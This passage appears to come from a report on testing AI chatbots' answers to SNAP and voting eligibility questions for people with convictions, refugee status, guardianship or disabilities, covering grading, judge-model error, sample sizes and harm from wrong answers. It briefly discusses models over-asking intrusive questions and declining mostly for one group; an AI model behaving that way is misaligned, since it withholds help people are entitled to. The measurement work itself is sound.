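|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 36.3 | 0 |
| Ordinary prompt | GPT-4o | 38.1 | 27.2 |
| Written reasoning before each step | GPT-4o | 35.7 | 15.8 |
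| Written reasoning before each step | Llama 3.1 70B | 42.2 | 23.7 |
| ProADA | GPT-4o | 55.6 | 16.5 |

ProADA did much better than the other methods and needed few questions, but it was still not accurate enough to rely on. It got 63.3 percent of the predictions right on the diverse set and 86.8 percent on the realistic one. A program that always answered no would score 84.5 percent on the realistic set, because only 15.5 percent of the correct answers there are yes. On the diverse set, ProADA wrongly answered no in 61 percent of the cases in which the household qualified. One of the researchers did the same task by hand for 39 predictions from that set and got 89.7 percent right.

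The mix of yes and no answers could account for much of the 23-point difference in accuracy between the two sets, because always answering no would score 52.1 percent on the diverse set. The difference may therefore overstate how much harder unusual cases are. All the models are also old now, and newer ones would probably write better code and ask better questions.

Toles and colleagues describe two failures that are especially relevant to people in unusual situations. All the methods overlooked uncommon cases, such as children who live with their parents but whom the parents don't claim as tax dependants. ProADA also couldn't continue when a user replied "I don't know". Someone applying for SNAP in North Carolina may well not know whether an old conviction was a Class G or a Class H felony. A better system would explain what each possibility means and tell the person to check the court record.

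### Scoring the questions a model asks

A model can end a conversation with a wrong answer because it failed to ask about the decisive fact, or because it asked and then misapplied the rule. The final answer alone doesn't distinguish these failures, so the tester can list the decisive facts in each scenario, meaning those that would reverse the answer if they changed. A grader then records whether the model asked about each one before reaching a conclusion and whether it used the reply correctly.

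The grader should also give credit for a conditional answer. For example, a model might tell a South Carolina user that they qualify unless they have a felony drug conviction for conduct after 22 August 1996. This answer covers the exception without requiring the user to disclose anything.

If the score rewarded relevant questions without penalising irrelevant ones, a model could score well by asking everybody about their criminal record and immigration status. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of over-asking. When prompted to ask if crucial details were missing, Claude Opus 5 recognised 84 percent of the incomplete consultations but also asked for more information in 39 percent of the complete ones.

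*PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) penalises some unnecessary questions. It includes 60 consultations adapted from real Chinese cases, with important facts deliberately left out. A model earns three points for asking about a fact that decides the case, two points for a fact that substantially affects it, and one point for a detail. It loses a point for a single question about an irrelevant personal characteristic, such as the client's gender, and three or more if it keeps asking or treats the characteristic as grounds for liability. A question that links a group of people to crime reduces the whole score to zero.

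Under this system, a model that asks one decisive question and one intrusive question still gains two points. For eligibility, reporting two rates would be more informative: how often the model asks about a sensitive fact when the answer depends on it, and how often it asks when the answer doesn't.

Whether a question is necessary depends on the law and on what the user has already written. Asking a new SNAP applicant about drug felonies is reasonable in South Carolina but pointless in Virginia, which has opted out of the ban. Immigration status matters for an applicant who hasn't mentioned citizenship, but not for someone who wants to know how to replace a lost payment card. An agent like ProADA should be better at avoiding unnecessary questions, because correct code for Virginia would never check for a drug conviction. In South Carolina, the code could check income first and skip the drug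 felony question for anyone whose income is too high.

The tester should also check whether the model's questions depend on who the user seems to be, for example by sending the same opening message in English and in Spanish and comparing how often the replies include a question about immigration status.

### Sorting the answers

The next table uses six grades because marking answers only right or wrong would treat a missing detail the same as a false statement that someone is ineligible. The examples involve the two North Carolina refugees from the earlier matched pair. The one with a green card qualifies for SNAP, and the one whose application is pending doesn't qualify yet.

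| Grade | Applicant | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Has a green card | You can qualify now, without a five-year wait |
| Incomplete | Has a green card | Some people with green cards have to wait five years |
| False no | Has a green card | You have to wait five years |
| False yes | Application pending | A pending application is enough |
| Outdated | Application pending | Refugees qualify for SNAP |
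| Declined | Either | I can't advise on this, so please ask your county office |

These grades overlap. The outdated answer is also a false yes, because it tells an ineligible person that they qualify. If a grader had to choose one label, the count of false yeses would depend on which label took priority. Recording the conclusion and the reason for any error in separate columns avoids this problem.

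Grading the reason in a separate column also identifies correct conclusions with bad explanations. If a model answered that the green card holder qualifies because all refugees do, the conclusion would be right but the reason would be out of date. The same model would probably answer, wrongly, that the second applicant qualifies too.

### When a model declines to answer

Declining is the safest response when a model can't establish the answer, as long as it tells the user where to find it. But if the model declines mostly for one group, that group gets less help, and the usual accuracy figure may not show this.

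Suppose a model answers 100 ordinary questions and gets 90 right. It declines 60 of 100 questions about guardianship and gets 36 of the other 40 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered is 90 percent for both groups, but 90 people with ordinary questions got a correct answer, compared with 36 who asked about guardianship. Counting refusals as errors would reveal this difference, but it would penalize a refusal as much as a wrong answer that could mislead someone. The tester should report the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers for each group.

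Models vary widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, takes the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

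These rates come from general factual questions and could differ for eligibility questions. If they carried over, and each model lacked the answer to 30 of 100 edge cases, GPT-6.2 Astra would answer about 18 of those 30 wrongly and decline the other 12. Gemini 4 Argon would answer one wrongly and decline 29, so it would mislead far fewer people.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

Grading thousands of free-text answers by hand is expensive, so most testers use a judge model, which also makes mistakes. Vals AI compared four candidate judges with SNAP experts on 20 answers and chose Claude Opus 4.7, which agreed with the experts on 80.6 percent of 124 criteria. The judge and the experts both passed 67 criteria and both failed 33. The judge failed 15 that the experts passed, and passed seven that they failed. These published counts add up to only 122.

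According to these counts, the judge passes 67 of 82 good answers (81.7 percent) and fails 33 of 40 bad ones (82.5 percent), where "answer" means the part of a reply that one criterion covers. Let s be the first rate, f the second and t the true share of good answers. The score that the judge reports is then

observed score = s × t + (1 − f) × (1 − t)

The first term covers good answers that the judge passes, and the second covers bad answers that it passes by mistake. Solving for t gives

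t = (observed score − (1 − f)) / (s + f − 1)

The judge's errors pull every score towards the middle. A perfect model would score only about 82 percent, and a model that met no criteria would score 17.5 percent. If a model scores 60 percent on ordinary questions and 40 percent on edge cases, its true scores are about 66 and 35 percent, so the errors have shrunk a gap of 31 points to 20. Correcting for these errors would raise Claude Opus 5's leading score from 76.93 percent to about 93 percent, so the benchmark may considerably understate how good the best models are.

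However, the correction depends on rates estimated from very few examples. With only 40 bad answers, the true value of f could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 91 percent, so the corrected edge-case score could range from 16 to 43 percent even if s were known exactly. All 20 answers that experts graded came from GPT-5.5, so the judge's error rates could differ for other models, including other versions of Claude.

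It is a more serious problem if the judge makes more mistakes on edge cases than on ordinary questions. For example, it might miss an exception that the rubric doesn't spell out. The next table starts with a judge that correctly grades 90 percent of good answers and 90 percent of bad ones, then changes one of its error rates for edge cases only.

| Judge's behaviour on edge cases | True scores, ordinary and edge | Observed scores, ordinary and edge | True gap | Observed gap |
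|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on ordinary questions | 90% and 60% | 82% and 58% | 30 points | 24 points |
| Passes half of the bad answers | 90% and 60% | 82% and 74% | 30 points | 8 points |
| Fails 30 percent of the good answers | 80% and 80% | 74% and 58% | None | 16 points |

In the second row, the judge makes the same legal mistakes as the model, which hides most of a real gap. In the third, it rejects correct answers that depart from the default rule, which makes a gap appear where none exists. Correcting both groups' scores with the judge's average error rates would not fix either problem.

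A judge model's reliability can vary with the material it grades. Shi and colleagues compared judge models' scores with those of legal experts. GPT-5.1's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.81 on case analyses but only 0.47 on consultations (1 would be a perfect correlation). The figures for Gemini 3.0 Pro were 0.81 and 0.86. A tester who had checked GPT-5.1 only on case analyses would have badly overestimated how well it grades consultations.

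Experts should therefore grade a sample of answers from each group, without seeing the judge's grades, so that the tester can correct each group's score using the judge's error rates for that group. The tester can also reduce errors by giving the judge the reference answer and a narrower task. Zhang and colleagues' judge agreed with experts 96 percent of the time when extracting a model's predicted outcome, compared with 89 percent when deciding whether a question targeted the missing fact. To detect false yeses and false noes, the judge could extract the model's conclusion, and software could compare it with the reference answer. The experts would then have more time for incomplete answers, which are harder to grade.

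## How many questions are needed, and how to compare small groups

Even with perfect grading, six questions about a group give very little information about a model's accuracy for that group. If a model gets three of the six right, the 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 19 to 81 percent, so the model could be mostly wrong or mostly right. Across repeated tests, 95 percent of such intervals should contain the true accuracy. Vals AI's citizenship score, which was close to half, came from six SNAP questions.

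### The interval for one group

This range is a Wilson interval, after the statistician who published the method in 1927. It contains every possible true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising. If the true accuracy is t, scores on n random questions typically differ from t by about √(t(1 − t)/n), which is called the standard error. The Wilson interval keeps each value of t that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed score p. Solving for t gives

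(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.5 and n = 6, this is 0.50 plus or minus 0.31.

A simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), is more common but fails on small tests. If a model gets all six questions right, the formula gives an interval from 100 to 100 percent, which wrongly shows no uncertainty. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 61 to 100 percent.

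*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the simpler approach for tests with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred. In that paper's simulations with 100 questions, the simpler approach's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson intervals did well even on much smaller tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends Wilson intervals for right-or-wrong answers. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions.

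The next table shows how slowly the interval narrows when a model gets 80 percent of the questions right.

| Questions | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 74% to 85% |
| 500 | 76% to 83% |

### Comparing two separate sets of questions

A comparison needs more questions than a single estimate, because both scores are uncertain. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80 percent on ordinary questions and 60 percent on edge cases. Testers conventionally accept a 5 percent chance of reporting a gap when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (the power). If a and b are the two accuracies and m is their mean, each group needs

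n = [1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

Here m is 0.7, so n = (1.270 + 0.532)² / 0.2² = 81.2. The test needs 82 ordinary questions and 82 edge cases.

For a 10-point gap, between 80 and 70 percent, the number rises to 294 questions of each kind. A 5-point gap takes 1,094 of each, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

With only 30 questions of each kind, the test would detect the 20-point gap about 39 percent of the time. A small test that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the groups get equally good answers.

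### What matched pairs gain

Matched pairs need fewer questions. Suppose a model answers 100 pairs, each with an ordinary version and an edge version:

| | Edge version right | Edge version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version right | 64 | 22 |
| Ordinary version wrong | 4 | 10 |

The model gets 86 percent of the ordinary versions right and 68 percent of the edge versions, a gap of 18 points. Only the 26 pairs with one right and one wrong answer affect this gap. The gap's margin of error is 1.96 × √(26 − 18²/100) / 100, or about 9 points either way.

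McNemar's exact test checks whether chance could explain the 26 disagreements. If the edge fact made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as lopsided as 22 to 4, in either direction, would then be about 0.0005. Arawjo prefers the mid-p test, a slightly less cautious version that counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. It gives about 0.0003.

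Treating the same answers as two unrelated sets would widen the margin to about 11 points. We would then need about 149 questions of each kind, or 298 instead of 200, to match the precision of the 100 pairs. How much pairing reduces the number of questions needed depends on how often the model fails both versions. If its errors on the two versions were unrelated, we would expect only four or five pairs with both answers wrong instead of ten, and pairing would not reduce the number at all.

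Miller gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models on the same questions that also works for comparing two versions of a question. If a model gets one version right and the other wrong in 26 percent of pairs, detecting a 10-point gap in accuracy takes about 197 pairs, compared with 294 separate questions of each kind. A test with only five pairs can never reach the 5 percent significance level, because even if all five differ in the same direction, the p-value is 0.06.

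### Answers that are not independent

All these calculations assume that the questions, or pairs, are independent. The 100 pairs would not be independent if they came from ten exceptions with ten stories each. A model that had never learned two of the exceptions could fail all 20 of their edge versions because of only two gaps in its knowledge. McNemar's test would then give a p-value that was much too small.

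Clustered standard errors correct for this by treating related answers as a group, or cluster. Miller's formula is

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different answers i and j in the same cluster. If answers in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

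If a test has 100 edge cases, ten from each of ten exceptions, and a model gets every question right on eight exceptions and every question wrong on the other two, it scores 80 percent. The ordinary formula gives a margin of error of 8 points, but the clustered formula gives 25, about the same as for a test of ten questions. Real cases are usually less extreme. Miller found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10 percent on RACE-H, another reading test.

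Asking the same question repeatedly also adds less information than it seems to. Averaging over several runs reduces the randomness in a model's answers but not the randomness in which questions the tester chose. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, a second run reduces the variance by a third, and further runs can never bring the total reduction above two-thirds. On the same assumptions, asking 20 questions 50 times each produces 1,000 answers but is only about as precise as asking 58 independent questions once each. Repeats can add even less, as with the spacecraft cases that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong in all ten runs.

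Using several models and several grading criteria creates the same problem. Vals AI's questions have about seven criteria each, so asking 12 models six citizenship questions would produce about 504 grades. Treating those grades as independent would give a margin of error of only 4 points. But grades for the same question can be correlated, so each question is a cluster. N grades in clusters of equal size m are equivalent to N / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent grades, where r is the correlation between grades in the same cluster. With 84 grades per question and a correlation of 0.3, the 504 grades are equivalent to about 19 independent grades, and the margin of error is about 22 points.

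The simplest remedy is to average all the runs and criteria for a question into one score before calculating the error. If the claim is about models in general, the tester can average over models too. Stories built on the same exception should still be in the same cluster. *evalci* (2026), a Python library that builds on Miller's work, handles repeated answers and paired comparisons.

A test with only a few exceptions needs more care. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. Only a Bayesian model worked at every size they tried. In that model, each cluster has its own accuracy, which varies around an overall accuracy that the model also estimates.

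How to count the clusters also depends on what the score is meant to measure. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. If a test covers every exception in a state's manual, the choice of exceptions adds no sampling uncertainty, but the stories about each exception are still a sample of the many situations people could describe.

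NIST recommends considering mixed models, which separately estimate how much accuracy varies between questions and how much a language model's answers vary when it gets the same question again. Mixed models often give narrower intervals, but they require more assumptions about the data.

### Oversampling rare cases and reweighting

The earlier example had 10,000 questions, with error rates of 5 percent on ordinary questions and 30 percent on edge cases. Testing 500 of each and reweighting the results recovered the true average. The test included every edge case but only 1 in 19 ordinary questions, so each ordinary question tested gets 19 times the weight of an edge case.

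Kawano and colleagues stress that this method requires every question to have a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Each question's weight is one divided by that chance.

The next table shows the loss of precision from oversampling when the tester can grade only 400 answers. It uses the same error rates and treats the 10,000 questions as part of a much larger stream. The margins are in percentage points either way and come from the simpler formula, which is good enough for planning.

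| Ordinary questions and edge cases graded | Edge-case accuracy | Gap between groups | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 and 20 (their natural shares) | ±20.1 | ±20.2 | ±2.3 |
| 200 and 200 | ±6.4 | ±7.0 | ±2.9 |
| 100 and 300 | ±5.2 | ±6.7 | ±4.1 |

An equal split makes the edge-case estimate three times as precise and hardly affects the estimate of the average. Shifting another 100 questions to edge cases barely improves the estimate of the gap but makes the estimate of the average noticeably worse. An equal split is a sensible default when the main aim is to measure the gap.

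Reweighting can't correct a wrong assumption about how common edge cases are. If testers publish accuracy for each group, readers can apply their own weights without rerunning the test.

### People in more than one group

A disabled refugee with a conviction belongs to three of the four groups. Four yes-or-no characteristics have 16 combinations, so 82 questions for each would require 1,312 questions in total. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing model performance by subgroup, lets the user set a minimum group size and limit how many characteristics to combine. These limits keep the analysis manageable but can leave out the people with the most complicated cases.

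The alternative is to borrow information from related groups, which statisticians call pooling. In a simple regression, each characteristic adds a fixed amount to the error rate. Suppose the error rate is 5 percent for ordinary questions, and a disability adds 5 percentage points, a refugee background 10 and a conviction 15. The regression predicts a 35 percent error rate for questions about someone with all three, even if the test has few such questions. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports that a method of this general kind gave reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations, and that it was considerably more accurate than analysing each group separately.

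The prediction depends heavily on how the effects are combined. Many regressions for right-or-wrong answers add effects on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of an error divided by the chance of a correct answer. Adding the same separate effects this way gives a predicted error rate of 64 percent for the combination instead of 35 percent. Without questions about the combination, a tester could not tell which prediction was closer.

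A combination of identities can fare worse than each identity alone just because their separate effects add up. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows that audits often mistake this for a combined effect, meaning one beyond that sum. The researchers built 150 artificial datasets in which identities had separate effects but no combined effect. A common method, which flags a combination if it fares worse than each identity alone, wrongly flagged an average of 66 of the 738 subgroups in each dataset. Comparing each subgroup with the sum of the separate effects reduced that average to 0.09. The second method also found 84 percent of the combined effects that the researchers planted, while an improved version of the common method found 32 percent.

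The audit examined how models describe invented Indian people, not whether legal answers are correct. Whether the effects of separate characteristics simply add up still matters for fixing errors. If the 35 percent in the example is the sum of three separate effects, a developer who fixes each exception also fixes the combination. If the true rate is 55 percent, the developer also needs questions that test the combination itself. Either way, the person with all three characteristics is at least seven times as likely to get a wrong answer as someone with an ordinary question.

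The assumption that separate effects add up is doubtful in eligibility law, because one exception can cancel another. For example, a disability removes the five-year SNAP wait for a former parolee with a green card. The regression should therefore include a separate term wherever one rule overrides another, and the test should include enough questions to estimate each term.

Hierarchical models take a weighted average of a group's own results and the regression's prediction. Suppose a model gets five of ten questions about a combination wrong, the regression predicts 35 percent, and true error rates typically differ from such predictions by about 10 points. Under the formula that Kawano and colleagues use, the group's own result gets a weight of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.025), or 29 percent, and the combined estimate is 39 percent. If the true error rate is 50 percent, the regression's prediction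 is 15 points too low and the combined estimate is still 11 points too low.

The two main assumptions are that each group's estimate has roughly normal errors and that the regression describes the groups well. Kawano and colleagues warn that both matter most in the smallest groups. They also found that pooling on its own barely helped. In a test with about 27 graded questions for each of 34 task types, the typical error of the estimates was 8.2 points without pooling. The best method reduced it to 5.9 points, mainly by using data on how often earlier models had answered each question correctly. Researchers could collect similar data for an eligibility test by running several older models on all its questions.

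*DEPART* (2026) applies a hierarchical model to tests in many languages, where many combinations of language and benchmark have only one result. The same structure could separate the effects of model, state and exception, but it would not make up for missing questions about a particular combination of these.

### Testing many subgroups

If a model's true error rate is the same for every group, a tester who makes 16 independent comparisons at the 5 percent significance level has a 56 percent chance of at least one false alarm. With 50 comparisons, the chance is 92 percent.

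The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses it when comparing each group of patients with everyone else. The matched-pair result (p = 0.0005) would remain significant after correcting for up to 93 comparisons. But the correction makes real gaps harder to detect. With 16 comparisons, distinguishing 80 from 60 percent takes about 150 questions per group instead of 82.

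Arawjo considers Bonferroni too strict when comparisons share questions, and recommends methods that lose less statistical power, such as Shaffer's procedure. Choosing a few comparisons before seeing the results helps even more. A tester might choose the error gaps for convictions, immigration status, guardianship and disability as the main comparisons, and check any other pattern with new questions.

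*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) offers another measure, which counts only the part of a gap that sampling noise can't plausibly explain. For the matched pairs, the 18-point gap, with its margin of 9, would count as about 9 points. This prevents false alarms from small groups, but it can also reduce a large gap to zero when the group has too few questions. A report that uses this measure should show the full interval beside it.

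### Reporting the worst group

The advantage of worst-group accuracy, the lowest score of any group, is that a developer can't raise it by improving answers only for other groups. It would have shown the problem in the earlier example, where a version of the model improved on average but made twice as many errors on edge cases.

However, the lowest of several noisy scores is usually below the model's true accuracy for that group. Suppose a model is 80 percent accurate for everyone, and a test has 400 questions. If the tester divides them into four equal groups, the lowest score will be about 76 percent on average. With 16 groups, it will be about 65 percent. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a study of image classifiers, describes this drop and suggests averaging the scores of the three worst groups instead.

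Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, are less optimistic about such averages. They used three tests with labelled groups to compare an initial prompt with versions that software had rewritten to improve accuracy. Averages over the worst groups were more repeatable than the single lowest score, but mainly because they ranked the prompts much as the overall average did. On a test of toxic comments, the lowest-scoring group stayed lowest in fewer than half of the resampled versions of the data. In another test, dividing the same examples into ten random groups reduced the number of statistically significant gains from 17 to zero.

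The worst-group score can also understate progress. Amharic started with the lowest accuracy of the languages, and one rewritten prompt raised it by 6.1 points. The worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, because German then became the lowest. Marchenko and Somov recommend reporting the change for the group that started out worst as well as the change in the worst-group score.

Anyone running an eligibility test should publish each group's score and interval and mark the worst group. To estimate that group's accuracy fairly, they can use half of the questions to identify it and the other half to measure it, or write new questions about it. If guardianship has the lowest score in the first half because of bad luck, its score should rise in the second. If it stays low, that is evidence of a real weakness.

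## From wrong answers to harm

A wrong answer does no damage if the user ignores it or somebody corrects it in time. The harm to expect from a question therefore depends on more than the error rate:

expected harm = chance of an error × chance that the person acts on it × cost of acting on it

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells 10 percent of the eligible people in each of two groups that they can't get SNAP. Many people in the first group have a caseworker, so only 40 percent of those who get the wrong answer act on it. They apply a month late and lose $188 each, the average monthly benefit. In the second group, 70 percent act on the wrong answer and go without benefits for six months, losing $1,128 each.

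The expected loss per question is 0.10 × 0.40 × $188, or about $7.50, in the first group and 0.10 × 0.70 × $1,128, or about $79, in the second. The harm to the second group is more than ten times as large, even though the chatbot is equally accurate for both. The chatbot's error rate for the second group would have to fall below 1 percent for that group's expected loss to match the first group's.

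Multiplying group averages can also understate the harm, because the people most likely to act on a wrong answer may be the ones with the most to lose. Suppose half of a group acts on wrong answers 20 percent of the time and loses $200 each time, while the other half acts on them 80 percent of the time and loses $1,000 each time. Multiplying the averages, 50 percent and $600, gives a loss of $300 per wrong answer, but the true average is $420.

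### Wrong answers about food assistance

When a chatbot wrongly tells people they can't get SNAP, the benefits they miss are hard to recover. An applicant whom the agency wrongly rejects gets a written notice, can ask for a hearing within 90 days, and can recover the lost benefits. Someone who never applies because of a chatbot's answer has no decision to appeal, and SNAP generally pays nothing for the months before an application. In the earlier example of a family of three, a drug conviction disqualifies the parent, but the children still qualify for $442 a month. If the parent reads that the family can't get SNAP and waits six months to apply, the family loses $2,652.

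A false yes does little harm if the person applies and answers every question truthfully, because the agency rejects the application and the applicant has wasted a few hours. It does more harm if the chatbot also leads the applicant to leave something out. If the same parent didn't report the conviction, the family might receive $688 a month, which is $246 too much. After six months, the family would owe $1,476.

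Federal regulations require states to pursue overpayments even when they result from a household's honest mistake or the agency's own error. For an honest mistake, the state can usually reduce later benefits by 10 percent or $10 a month, whichever is more. The family would lose about $44 a month for nearly three years. If the state established that the parent deliberately hid the conviction, the reduction would double and the parent could face a separate disqualification for fraud.

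Even so, the false no does more damage in this example. The family that received too much had extra money for food when it needed it and repays the debt slowly, while the other family permanently lost a larger sum.

### Wrong answers about voting

Wrongly telling someone that they can vote is usually worse than wrongly telling them that they cannot. A citizen who mistakenly believes that a conviction or guardianship bars them from voting suffers a serious loss, because they cannot recover that vote after election day. But a person who votes while ineligible can be jailed or deported.

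Crystal Mason, of Fort Worth, Texas, cast a provisional ballot in 2016 while she was on supervised release from federal prison. Election officials never counted it (Hartley, 2026, *Crystal Mason legal battle ends after Texas appeals court upholds acquittal*). In 2018, a judge nevertheless convicted her of illegal voting and sentenced her to five years. That conviction sent her back to federal prison for 10 months to complete her original sentence (Los Angeles Times, 2024, *Texas appeals court overturns voter fraud conviction for woman on probation*).

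In Texas, voting while ineligible is a crime only if the voter knew they were ineligible. At Mason's trial, a supervisor from the probation office testified that nobody there had told her she was ineligible, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas appeals court overturns Crystal Mason’s conviction, 5-year sentence for illegal voting* (2024). An appeals court reversed her conviction in 2024 because prosecutors had not proved that she knew.

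The case ended on 24 September 2026, when the state's highest criminal court rejected the prosecutors' appeal. The acquittal stands, so Mason will not serve the five years. Four of the nine judges disagreed with the outcome, and two of them thought the evidence of knowledge was sufficient, according to Nguyen's *Crystal Mason prevails in fight over illegal voting conviction* (2026).

No chatbot was involved in Mason's case. If a chatbot wrongly told someone they could vote, its answer might help their defence, as evidence that they believed they were eligible. But Mason won only after a decade of uncertainty and ten months in prison, so a good defence doesn't prevent most of the harm.

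Noncitizens have less protection. Section 1227 of title 8 of the U.S. Code makes a noncitizen deportable for voting in violation of any federal, state or local law. The exception covers only people who reasonably believed they were citizens, lived permanently in the United States before they turned 16, and have two parents who are or were citizens.

In *Fitzpatrick v. Sessions* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the removal of a Peruvian green card holder who had ticked a box claiming to be a citizen when she registered to vote at a driver's licence office, and then voted in 2006. The court rejected her argument that officials had authorised her to vote. A person who relied on a chatbot would have an even weaker argument, because a chatbot is not an official.

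Even a correct answer can be dangerous if it is incomplete. Some Maryland towns let noncitizens vote in local elections, and a reply that confirms this without mentioning that they can't vote in federal elections could lead someone to vote in both.

### What to answer when the chatbot is unsure

The difference in costs should affect what a chatbot tells people when it can't be certain. Let p be the probability that the person qualifies, Y the cost of a false yes and N the cost of a false no. Answering yes has an expected cost of (1 − p)Y, and answering no has an expected cost of pN. Yes is the better answer when

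p > Y / (Y + N)

If a wasted SNAP application costs someone $50 in time and travel, and wrongly being told they are ineligible costs them $1,128, the chatbot should say yes whenever the probability that they are eligible, p, is above about 4 percent. It should therefore tell almost anyone in doubt to apply, report everything and let the agency decide. If voting illegally is 50 times as bad as missing an election, the chatbot should tell someone they can vote only when p is above 98 percent. Below that, it should send them to the election office before they register.

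The 50 is invented, and people would disagree about the right number. The SNAP costs also vary. A family with an undocumented member may fear that an application will draw the attention of immigration officers, in which case $50 is far too low.

### What caseworkers did with wrong suggestions

The chance that someone acts on a wrong answer is harder to estimate than the cost. The best evidence comes from caseworkers rather than applicants. Gosciak and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers from California nonprofits between May and July 2025 and gave each 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP. Thirty-one answered without help. The other 94 saw a suggested answer from GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini beside each question. The team controlled how many suggestions were wrong and picked the most plausible wrong ones.

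Caseworkers got 49 percent right without a chatbot. Even the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 percent of the time, raised that by 8 points on average. Chatbots with 80 to 93 percent accuracy raised it by 24 points, and those with 96 to 100 percent accuracy raised it by 27.

That average includes the harm done by wrong suggestions. The team had wrong suggestions to show for 35 of the questions, and on these, seeing one lowered caseworkers' accuracy by an estimated 18 points compared with seeing no suggestion. The raw averages, in the last row of the table, differ by slightly more. The final column, calculated from the other three, gives the accuracy a chatbot would need for caseworkers to do as well with it as without it.

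| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

Almost any chatbot helps caseworkers on hard questions, because they get so few of those right on their own, but a chatbot that is right three times in four makes them less accurate on easy questions. The difference is probably smaller than the table shows, because the team sorted the questions by how well the unaided caseworkers did, and only four were easy.

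The caseworkers couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones. How accurate they thought the suggestions were had almost no correlation (0.04) with how accurate they really were. They reported following about 70 percent of the suggestions, and how often they agreed with the chatbot did not differ significantly with its quality. So a caseworker is a weaker safeguard than one might hope. Applicants, who usually know less about the rules, may be even less likely to notice an error, though the experiment didn't test them.

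The caseworkers also ignored some good advice. Those who saw only correct suggestions still got about a third of the hard questions wrong, so making a good chatbot nearly perfect did little to improve the caseworkers' accuracy.

The four questions whose answers depended on the client are the closest thing in the experiment to edge cases. Unaided caseworkers got 33 percent of them right, compared with 51 percent of the others. With correct suggestions, they got 68 and 80 percent right, and with wrong ones, 7 and 20 percent. Caseworkers did worse on these questions in all three conditions, though four questions are too few for a precise estimate.

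Based on these figures, a chatbot could help everyone and still leave people in unusual situations further behind. Suppose its suggestions are right 95 percent of the time on ordinary questions and 60 percent of the time on questions that depend on the client. Caseworkers would then get about 77 percent of the ordinary questions right and 43 percent of the others. Both scores are higher than without the chatbot, but the gap between them grows from about 17 points to 33.

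### Compared with the help people can get

The strongest objection to worrying about the gap is that a flawed chatbot may still be better than the alternative. The experiment offers some support for this, since trained caseworkers did better with a mediocre chatbot than alone. However, the 49 percent they scored alone is not a fair measure of human help, because Gosciak and colleagues asked them not to use Google or other tools, and 45 percent of them normally use Google more than once a day. The caseworkers also reported that only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. They would presumably do better with time to consult a manual or a colleague.

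The comparison also depends on how many people have a caseworker at all, and the evidence on that is thin. Vals AI notes that phone waits at state SNAP offices often exceed an hour. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems. Noncitizens facing removal may hire a lawyer, but the government doesn't have to pay for one.

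None of these figures compares the four groups, and the groups may not all have less help than other people. A recent refugee may have a resettlement agency, a person under guardianship has a guardian, and someone on parole has a supervising officer. But these helpers may not know the rule either. When Mason voted, the office supervising her had not told her that she couldn't.

Whether a chatbot with a given error rate helps or harms a community overall depends on what people would have done without it. Imagine 100 eligible people with old convictions. The chatbot correctly tells 75 of them that they qualify for SNAP and wrongly tells 25 that they don't, and everyone follows its answer. If only 40 would have applied on their own, the chatbot leads 35 more people to apply. If 90 would have applied, perhaps because a local charity already tells people leaving prison to do so, 15 fewer people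 apply.

The argument is much weaker for voting. Someone who is unsure whether they can vote and does nothing loses a vote but runs no legal risk, so a chatbot that wrongly tells even a few people they can vote can leave a group worse off than if it had given no answer.

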